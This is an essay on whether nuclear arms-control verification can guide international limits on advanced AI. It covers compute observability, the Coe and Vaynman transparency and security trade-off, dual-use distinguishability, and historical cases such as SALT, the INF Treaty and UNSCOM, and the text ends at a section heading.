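# Observing AI capabilities and nuclear arsenals: what mutual restraint requires rivals to see

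## Mutual restraint between rivals and why it depends on observation

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Much of it depends on mutual restraint, in which rivals each limit a dangerous capability because the others do too. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained parts of their nuclear competition this way from the 1960s onward, and scholars now ask whether rival states could do the same with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). In both cases, each party has to find out whether the others are keeping to the limits. This requires observability, which is how reliably and how soon one state can learn what another possesses or is building. Nuclear forces seemed fairly observable because they involved missile silos, test explosions and radioactive metals. An AI system is mostly a computer file, but producing and running it takes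 a great deal of hardware, and much of the hope for agreements on AI depends on observing that hardware.

### Binding without a ruler

*Bounding Power* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, presents a general theory of mutual restraint, arguing that people's security depends on whether something restrains violent power. Under anarchy, where no authority stands above the actors, people become insecure once everyone within reach can do everyone else severe harm. Hierarchy, the rule of one over the rest, ends that danger but leaves the ruler unrestrained, and a government can threaten its subjects as gravely as a foreign army can. Deudney concludes that both arrangements leave violent power unrestrained, and his alternative is "negarchy", an order in which the members hold each other in check. In an interview (Theory Talks, *Theory Talk #60*), he explains that he calls the theory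 republican because he defines republics as associations based on popular sovereignty and mutual limits on power.

Some restraints on political actors come from their circumstances. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), in a review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, points to geographical barriers and the absence of advanced weapons; where these are missing, political actors have to build restraints themselves. On Deudney's account, nuclear weapons removed the circumstantial restraints for the whole planet. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) argues that the world must now expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy. States used to form when one group overpowered its neighbors, but nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival and very hard to conquer one, so nobody can found a world state by conquest. He expects instead a growing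 body of authoritative mutual restraints, along with smaller and slower nuclear forces, and he regards arms control as an early form of this.

Deudney's later *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024) proposes a union whose members give up all deployed nuclear weapons, keep the right to withdraw, and set up no general enforcer. Citizens of a state can rely on the police to deal with an armed neighbor, but each member of this union would have to satisfy itself that the others were complying. The plan therefore includes extensive mutual monitoring, and Deudney offers as a model the Antarctic Treaty, under which inspectors may visit at short notice.

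### A limit that nobody can check

Suppose two rivals agree to stop building a weapon. Each would rather both stop than both continue, but each most fears being the only one to stop. If compliance and cheating look the same from outside, each has only the other's word. Even two governments that intend to comply may then cheat as a precaution, because each knows the other cannot see its good faith and so might cheat too.

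Something close to this happened in 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs. A State Department study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed handing atomic materials, plants and know-how to an international agency. The historian Campbell Craig uses this episode to argue against Deudney. His *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* says Washington dropped the idea because it was unwilling to risk giving up the bomb and then discovering that the Soviet Union had secretly built one. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating was not enough. Moscow worried about having to open its territory to inspectors drawn largely from the West while the Americans still held their arsenal. The version that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations made this worse, because it delayed any American concession until inspection was complete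 and denied the Soviet Union a veto over punishment. The talks failed that year.

Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could give both sides the assurance they wanted. He also concludes that Deudney's order would in practice be led by the United States, which illiberal nuclear powers would reject. The episode supports him on total disarmament, but it is weaker evidence about limits that leave both sides armed. A few hidden warheads could be decisive if both rivals were supposed to have none, but would matter little if each kept thousands. How much certainty a state needs therefore depends on what it has agreed to give up, and the superpowers later signed treaties on evidence that fell well short of an absolute guarantee.

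Not every limit needs formal inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of past arms control attempts by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists several agreements that had no formal system of checking, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas. A state attacked with gas knows it at once. Violations of limits on use are often obvious in this way, but a state can break a limit on development or storage behind closed doors without revealing it. The survey concludes that states must be able to observe compliance somehow. It adds that the openness that would reassure a rival may also show that rival where to strike. Political scientists have since formally analyzed how much each side must see and what it loses by being seen.

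### What an observer wants to know

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. Two governments with the same photographs may judge differently. Some of the evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which need no cooperation from the other side. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s relied on these. On-site inspection requires the inspected state to give foreign or international inspectors access to a facility. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both provide for it.

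A government may watch a rival to learn different things. The simplest to learn is what the rival already has, at least when it is large and stays in place. Seeing what the rival is building gives the government advance warning. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, and CNAS suggests this may be because its parties assumed they could watch each other's battleships being built.

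The capabilities of a rival's systems are harder to see. A guided bomb may look just like an unguided one. Negotiators have often dealt with such cases by limiting something visible instead of the capability that worried them. Several Cold War treaties, for example, restricted whole classes of missile regardless of what they carried, because a ban on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to check. The drawback is that such limits also cover weapons nobody objected to.

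States cannot directly observe a rival's intentions, but they can arrange their arsenals so that intentions matter less. This is the purpose of the "recessed" arsenal that Deudney describes. Participating states would dismantle their weapons and keep only the means of rebuilding them, in isolated, heavily protected sites that are alike in every country. A leader who decided on nuclear war would then need time to prepare, which would give the others time to notice. The remaining danger is breakout, in which a state moves from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can detect the attempt and act on it. Observation shortens the time others need to detect the attempt, and a well-chosen limit lengthens the time the cheater needs to finish.

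### The parts of an AI system

The same questions arise about AI, but the technology is less familiar. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. Developers obtain the weights by training. Usually, a computer gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers or completed tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

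Both stages consume compute, the processing that specialized chips carry out. Developers house these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. An amount of compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For a training run the total is roughly

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of running time.

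Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Twice as many chips reach the same total in half the time, so an observer who has counted the chips still does not know what their owner has done with them. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. Some proposed agreements set a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which the rules apply.

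An AI power possesses chips, which are physical objects, and model weights, which are data. It develops new models through training runs inside data centers, which may look much like other heavy computing. An observer cannot tell what the models can do by looking at the building from outside. The AI power's intentions are no easier to read than those of a nuclear power, and military use of the technology is harder to separate from civilian use because one model can serve both.

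CNAS points out a further difficulty with inspection. If the difference between a permitted and a forbidden system lies in the software, a state can update the software on many machines at once after the inspectors leave. Building missiles or enrichment plants takes far longer. With software, the cheater's interval discussed in the previous section may shrink to hours. The survey describes inspection as a weak remedy unless technical methods, such as continuous monitoring of the software, close this gap.

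### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Differences of this kind have led many writers to doubt that nuclear history can guide AI policy at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by scholars who think it can. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", and then followed up reference lists. She considered works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that offered no recommendations, invoked the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, or argued for extending existing agreements to military uses of AI, which left 43 works.

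They fall into four groups by subject: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Verification is a dominant theme in the group on institutions and agreements, where many authors doubt that anyone could check software as inspectors check nuclear material. Hatz contrasts their view with Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. Baker argues that the problem might become no larger than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if agreements focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance.

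Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon is a narrow kind of military device. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the analogy useful despite them. It gives scholars concepts to adapt, as when Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which rivals could each attack the other's AI infrastructure. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which Boudreaux and colleagues trace to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. And because governments once seriously discussed international control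 of atomic energy, scholars can propose equally bold schemes for AI and expect others to consider them.

This is a fair defense of reading nuclear history but a weaker defense of borrowing from it. Hatz's selection rules favor writers who already thought the comparison worth making, so they unsurprisingly found uses for it. She also counts a nuclear policy that would not work for AI as a lesson, so the comparison can hardly fail as a source of caution. A government that means to restrain itself because it can count a rival's chips needs more than concepts and warnings, because its plan depends on chips resembling nuclear material in the respects that make cheating visible.

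In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) notes that governments can track the chips that train AI models as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. McNamara also warns that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once invented, which would put serious pressure on any effort to stop their spread.

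### Three nuclear features and their AI counterparts

Nuclear powers could count each other's weapons, up to a point. The main American-Soviet treaties dealt mostly with delivery systems, as Deudney stresses, and a satellite photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads its missile carries. The nearest thing to a warhead in AI is a running copy of a model, and its owner can make another wherever there are chips to run it.

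Rivals could also detect each other's nuclear tests, because an explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive particles. Deudney counts test bans among the most effective arms control measures because they hamper the development of new weapons as well as their deployment. An AI developer tests a model by giving it tasks on a computer, which can happen without a foreign government noticing. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's own reports or get access to the model.

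Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce. Deudney estimates that the world's whole stock would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. Advanced chips are usually proposed as the AI equivalent. They are physical objects, leading developers need them in large numbers, and few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues favor governing AI through its hardware, but Hatz reports that they concede two limits to the parallel. Chips give off no radiation, which makes a hidden stock harder to find. And once a model has been trained, its owner can release the weights, which would let others use it without acquiring the chips needed to train it.

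## How much each side must see and what being seen costs

Chips might play the role in AI arms control that uranium and plutonium played in nuclear arms control. Whether they can depends on how closely a rival would have to watch them and what else it would learn by watching. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a formal account of both factors. Arming is expensive, and two governments could in principle save the money by negotiating the settlement that an arms race would lead to, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. A state that refuses must therefore have something to lose from being inspected.

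### When a rival's own intelligence is enough

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that may arm and one that monitors it. They dispute issues that they could divide between them. In each period the monitoring state either offers a division or acts against its rival, through an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, help for a coup or a matching buildup. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions alike because each requires some sacrifice and serves to preserve the monitoring state's relative power. If the rival accepts the offer, it then decides in secret whether to spend money on arming. If it succeeds in arming, it reveals this at once, because it wants the bargaining power that comes with its weapons. The monitoring state's intelligence may or may not detect an attempt that fails in that period.

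With no deal, the rival keeps trying to arm, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or fights. A deal would spare them these costs: the monitoring state offers more generous terms and the rival refrains from arming. When the monitoring state has only its own intelligence to go on, such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: how much a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now |
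| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
| S | Surplus from the deal: the total value at stake, minus what both sides would get if the deal collapsed |
| k | Cost of one period's attempt to arm |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it is armed |
| V | What the arming state can expect if its rival catches and punishes it |

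The right side of the condition measures the temptation to cheat. The arming state spends k now for a chance λ of being armed next period, and W − V is how much better off it would be armed than punished. The left side measures what the arming state risks by cheating. The monitoring state learns of the cheating if the attempt succeeds, and may also notice a failed attempt. In either case, the arming state loses its reward for complying. That reward can be at most S, because above S the monitoring state would do better by abandoning the deal.

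Coe and Vaynman define the transparency requirement as the lowest chance of detection at which a state no longer gains by cheating. Suppose δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 1 and W − V = 5. If an attempt to arm has a one in ten chance of succeeding in each period (λ = 0.1), the right side is 0.375 and the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ, so τ, the chance of detection, must be at least 0.33. The monitoring state has to catch about a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If λ doubles to 0.2, the right side rises to 0.85, the left side becomes 0.19 + 0.76τ, and the required chance of detection rises to about 87 percent.

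These figures hold S and V fixed for illustration, although in the model both depend on the other quantities. The formula for V in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* caps W − V at about 4.6 in the second case, which would lower the required chance to roughly three quarters. Either way, the faster a state can arm, the more of its attempts the other side has to catch.

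The size of the prize also matters. If W − V falls from 5 to 3 while λ stays at 0.1, the required chance drops from 33 percent to about 11. This is why, as Coe and Vaynman point out, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. The implications for AI are less encouraging. CNAS worries about software that a state can update on many machines at once, which in these terms means a high λ. Overlap with civilian activity makes matters worse by lowering τ, since the monitoring state may mistake the forbidden work it sees for something else.

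### What openness gives away

A state whose rival cannot see enough from outside can admit inspectors, allow overflights or report what it has. All of this raises τ, but it may also help the other side to fight. Inspectors can recruit sources or collect targets, and overflights may reveal weak defenses. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a second condition for deals with inspections. If M stands for what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict with a rival that has opened itself to inspection, the condition is

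1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value the two states can share over time, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side adds up what each could secure by breaking the deal. The monitoring state could attack while its rival is still open, which is worth M. The arming state could shut the inspectors out and begin to arm, giving up k for a chance λ of reaching W. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two have already divided before either defects. If the left side exceeds the right, no division of the total will keep both in the deal.

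In the example, with λ = 0.1, W = 13 and V = 8, the second condition holds only while M is no higher than about 11.6. Since S is 1, the monitoring state can expect 20 − 8 − 1 = 11 without a deal. If M also starts at 11, what the inspectors learn can add about 0.6 to it before the monitoring state does better by attacking. If the monitoring state's own intelligence catches 10 percent of attempts, and every further 10 points of detection through inspection add 0.1 to M, detection can safely rise to about 70 percent. The first condition requires only a little more than a third. If every 10 points add 0.4 instead, detection above 25 percent is dangerous. The arming state then cannot safely allow the third that its rival needs, so no level of openness works.

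Coe and Vaynman call this ceiling the security requirement, the most openness the inspected state can allow before the other side gains by exploiting it. A deal with inspections is possible only if the ceiling is at least as high as the transparency requirement.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections gave away nothing of military use, the states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by raising τ until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The proof assumes periods so short that little arming can happen within any one of them. With the fixed values used above, even certain detection would not deter cheating once λ passed about 0.22. The result therefore applies better to battleships and enrichment plants than to a capability that a state could acquire between two inspection reports.

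How much an inspection gives away depends on what is limited and who is inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning the material into bombs. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick, can be done at many military bases and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit more places and look more closely, and would see more secrets. Inspection is also less risky for a country with a free press, where civilian companies with no role in security own the relevant plants, than for one where the army runs the plants and helps keep the government in power.

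### Iraq, the interwar navies and SALT I

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq between 1991 and 2003 as an example of two requirements that no deal could meet together. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War and kept the people who could resume the work, so the temptation to cheat was high. American intelligence had missed much of the program, and even after the war Iraq hid parts of it until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, so UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection commission, was supposed to supply the missing information.

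Saddam's security depended on the same sites that inspectors most needed to see. He lived in presidential palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting him. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. Washington took its obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons to hide.

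Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would have been avoided without this trade-off. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the trade-off explains why Iraq obstructed inspections when it had little to conceal. It is much harder to know whether perfect inspections would have satisfied an American government that also wanted Saddam gone.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on armies and air forces. The naval limits needed no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another." Ships slightly over the tonnage limit could escape notice, but the Admiralty did not think this mattered much. The Admiralty's views support CNAS's guess about why the Washington Naval Treaty had no verification provision.

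Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because factories that made commercial planes could switch to bombers, and conscription let an army grow quickly. France wanted inspections for any limit on land or air forces. Britain had guaranteed France's security in the Treaty of Locarno, but its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, so it opposed inspections that would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

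Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have worked technically, since the Allies had already supervised German disarmament after 1919 and both London and Paris thought the supervision effective. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the same inspections as less effective. Inspectors had some 7,000 factories to check, many of which could make either civilian or military goods, and Rhein-Metall produced artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. If inspectors with a victor's powers could miss this, a voluntary treaty would have required very extensive access. That strengthens the case that the transparency and security requirements were incompatible, but it weakens the claim that secrecy was the only obstacle.

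The third case compares two attempts to limit long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' strategic forces at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them at home. In SALT I, signed in 1972, the superpowers limited missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could reliably observe launchers. The freeze would have covered missiles, but satellites could not count missiles inside silos, so SALT I limited silos and submarine launchers instead.

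Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the change differently. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space exploration and nuclear missiles, so an observer could see a rocket without knowing what it was for. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known launch pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither is complete. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a smaller arsenal, which gave it a reason to refuse regardless of what the satellites could see.

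### Telling military from civilian use

The disagreement over SALT I shows that seeing an object and recognizing its purpose are separate problems. Vaynman and Volpe build their theory on this difference. Their first dimension, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how its military and civilian versions are developed, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, the monitoring state needs more information before it can be confident that its rival is complying.

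Integration, the second dimension, is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe look at the range of tasks it performs and how cheaply users can adopt it. If a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one use will probably see others. For example, a visit to a civilian drone factory might reveal commercial secrets and how many military drones the country could build in wartime.

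They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Some of these changed character over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| Technology | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology until 1970 | Agreements, with various forms of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Nuclear technology; chemical technology; biotechnology until 1953; long-range rockets until 1970; hypersonic vehicles; firearms until 1840 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological arms, either narrow in scope or closely inspected; none on the other three |
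| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft, artillery and armored vehicles | Many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970 | No agreements apart from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

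Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row the "dead zone". The pattern fits their theory, but it is less conclusive than it looks in the table. They scored the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements had succeeded, and reduced each dimension to high or low. They also concede that some cases provide little evidence. For example, nobody had much reason to limit early firearms, and the victors of a war imposed the controls on airships. The dead zone contains only five cases, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on how well the detailed histories support the theory.

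### The isolation of nuclear technology

The table lists nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, though it is often described as easy to verify. Vaynman and Volpe rate it this way because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Much of the path to a weapon looks like an ordinary energy program. American officials worried about this from the 1950s onward, and a 1957 CIA report warned that a country with large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to begin a weapons program.

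Governments nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let countries produce nuclear material if the International Atomic Energy Agency could check how they used it. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this acceptance to the narrow role of nuclear technology. Nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military and industrial activity, so inspectors with full access to a reactor learn a great deal about the nuclear program and almost nothing about the country's tanks or air force.

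The main example is West Germany, whose officials complained in 1967 that the Soviet Union might use international inspectors to steal civilian nuclear technology, but raised no wider security concern. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, since Moscow could then confirm that they were not building a bomb and would have less reason to attack. This is a favorable case for inspection because West Germany was trying to prove that it had no nuclear weapons, so it had no arsenal to protect.

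An AI data center that looks like any other would pose a problem that nuclear inspectors have faced before. If it also handled military planning, commercial research and government records, it would pose a second problem, which inspectors mostly avoided because nuclear plants were isolated.

### The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons

Space technology shows what happens when a technology loses both advantages. In the 1960s satellites were expensive and had a few specialized uses, and outsiders could often work out what they did. In 1969 an American analyst showed that public information about a Soviet satellite's orbit and radio signals was usually enough to identify its type. The superpowers had already signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provision for monitoring. American officials considered inspecting launches but decided that their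 own intelligence was enough. They also feared that inspections would give the Soviet Union an opportunity to demand access to American spy satellite launches.

During the 1970s, spacecraft became more maneuverable and took on more tasks. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and commercial operators entered the market. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was a civilian vehicle but could not prove it. The Americans had similar suspicions about what Soviet satellites might carry.

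Further attempts in 1981–82 and 1987–89 also failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress in a report that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify from a distance, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections close enough to verify compliance, it said, would disclose too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the collapse of superpower relations at the end of 1979 does not explain the failure of the anti-satellite talks, because the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the same governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979. In the late 1980s the two sides also agreed on detailed inspections for intermediate-range missiles while the anti-satellite talks made no progress. These comparisons hold the political relationship roughly constant and vary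 the technology, which makes them the most persuasive evidence for the theory. They do not rule out the simpler explanation that one or both sides wanted the weapons.

### The verdict on AI and a reply

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe end by applying their theory to it. They expect military AI to look the same as civilian AI from outside, so an inspector would need access to a system's code to tell what it was for. They also expect AI to spread through the armed forces and the economy, so even a limited look at an algorithm could reveal something about other weapons or products. Because AI would have both problems in severe form, they predict that efforts to control military AI will fail even if rivals agree that limits would benefit them. They suggest that governments restrict behavior instead.

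In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), written at OpenAI, Alan Hickey agrees that foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, are highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish. But he objects to giving AI a single score, arguing that distinguishability changes from one stage of development to the next. He rates it very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for the software built around a model, and high for the military hardware that a model runs or steers.

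Hickey's reasoning about algorithms supports Vaynman and Volpe. Developers closely guard the details of their methods, and a model's general abilities serve both civilian and military users. Fine-tuning, a relatively cheap round of extra training on specialized data, can adapt a civilian model for military use. A weapon, by contrast, still has a range, a launcher and a place where it is deployed. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. He says this limit let the United States deploy it against Iran in 2009 without alarming Russia. He adds that more general models may weaken this reassurance, since software that can track one kind of missile may learn to track another.

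Computing power is the stage that matters most for agreements on AI development. According to Hickey, a monitoring state would have to locate the chips, learn whether they were being used for foundation models, tell training from inference, and find out whether the purpose was civilian or military. He thinks satellites and other sensors could help with the earlier steps, because training the most advanced models uses so much power and gives off so much heat. The last step is much harder. In 2024 he expected most military systems to need durable and secure chips more than the fastest ones, which would help an observer tell military from civilian use, but he made an exception for military research and the analysis of intelligence data. He also calls control of computing power a coarse tool, because it often restricts civilian and military users alike.

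Hickey's ratings are judgments, and unlike Vaynman and Volpe, he does not test them against cases. They show that the verdict on AI depends on where an inspector looks, but not that looking at chips solves the problem. Vaynman and Volpe separately scored a few technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, that they had left out of their 24 because these are not weapons in themselves. Both came out as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, which puts chips in the dead zone with the software they run.

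That does not settle the matter for chips either. Vaynman and Volpe excluded such technologies partly because states have had little reason to limit them, so the absence of past agreements is not evidence of whether one could work. Their scores also measure only whether an observer could tell military use from civilian use. That distinction matters for a treaty that bans only military AI, but much less for one that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model for any purpose.

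Coe and Vaynman raise a similar possibility in a footnote about the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would not have had to tell civilian trucks from army trucks, and national intelligence might have been enough to verify the ban. But the whole economy would have lost motor vehicles, and Coe and Vaynman note that their model does not include losses of this kind. A ceiling on training would cost the economy far less than a ban on computers, and it too would avoid the need to separate civilian from military uses. The verdict on AI therefore depends on the premise that an agreement must judge AI by what its software is for. Governments can reject that premise if they are willing to restrict civilian developers too.

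The verdict also assumes that an inspection detailed enough to be useful must expose the software. Whether that is true depends on what the inspector can see. The superpowers got around a similar problem in 1987 by agreeing on a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. If technical methods can show how a data center uses its chips without disclosing the models or data inside, high integration becomes less of an obstacle. Without such methods, the wide use of AI makes the security requirement very hard to meet, however few chips the treaty covers.

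Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. UNSCOM was supposed to be independent, but the CIA infiltrated it. An inspectorate for data centers would offer a spy more than UNSCOM did. As Hickey points out, a model's weights fit into relatively small files, so someone with enough access could leave with a working copy of the model.

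## Counting warheads and counting copies of a model

A thief who copied a model's weights would leave the developer with as many copies as before. Warheads cannot be copied this way, but the superpowers still mostly counted launchers rather than warheads. When they did limit warheads, they relied heavily on accounting rules.

### Launchers and accounting rules

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiators mainly wanted to keep either side from disarming the other in a surprise attack. A warhead in storage cannot take part in such an attack, so they limited the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver warheads. These were also large enough to photograph from space. The first American spy satellites, the Corona series, returned more than 800,000 photographs between 1959 and 1972 (Glaser, *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*,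 2024).

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators of SALT II relied on flight tests, which each side could track. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher of that type counted toward a lower ceiling. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. An American Peacekeeper counted as ten, however many it actually carried. This rule made the total easy to calculate, but the total was not an exact count of the warheads deployed.

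| Agreement | What it limited | How warheads counted | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers, frozen in number | Not counted | National technical means |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250 | Not counted, but lower ceilings for missiles with several warheads | National technical means |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, banned | Not counted | Inspections, monitoring at factory gates, national technical means |
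| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each type | Data exchanges, inspections, national technical means |
| SORT (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | "Operationally deployed", a term the parties left undefined | No provisions of its own |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, 1,550 warheads | Actual number on missiles, one for each bomber | Data exchanges, inspections, national technical means |

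Under New START, the parties counted the warheads each deployed missile actually carried but counted each bomber as one warhead. American and Russian bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so a count of their actual loads would usually have been zero. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks. The official total of 1,550 could therefore be hundreds lower than the number of warheads either side might use in a war.

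### The scanner at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty set a limit of zero on intermediate-range missiles. The two sides destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, and after that a single surviving missile would have been a violation. But the Soviet Union built a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, at Votkinsk in the Urals, where it had assembled the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, explains that this worried American officials because the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters.

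Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night, but they could not go inside. They measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and look into its open canister. They could X-ray the others with a machine called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of a missile inside its canister. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

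Getting the scanner running was harder than agreeing to use one. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings that housed it. According to a later section of the same chapter, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides were still arguing in March 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect. Soviet officials were concerned about X-ray safety and how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes. The history does not explain the concern about the tapes, but an inspector could use a stored image to study much more than the length of a stage. That month three railcars carrying missiles left without being scanned, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the site, and the scanner was working by the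 end of the month.

The system worked because a missile had to leave the factory on a railcar, through a gate, and could not fit into anything smaller.

### Ten missiles a year

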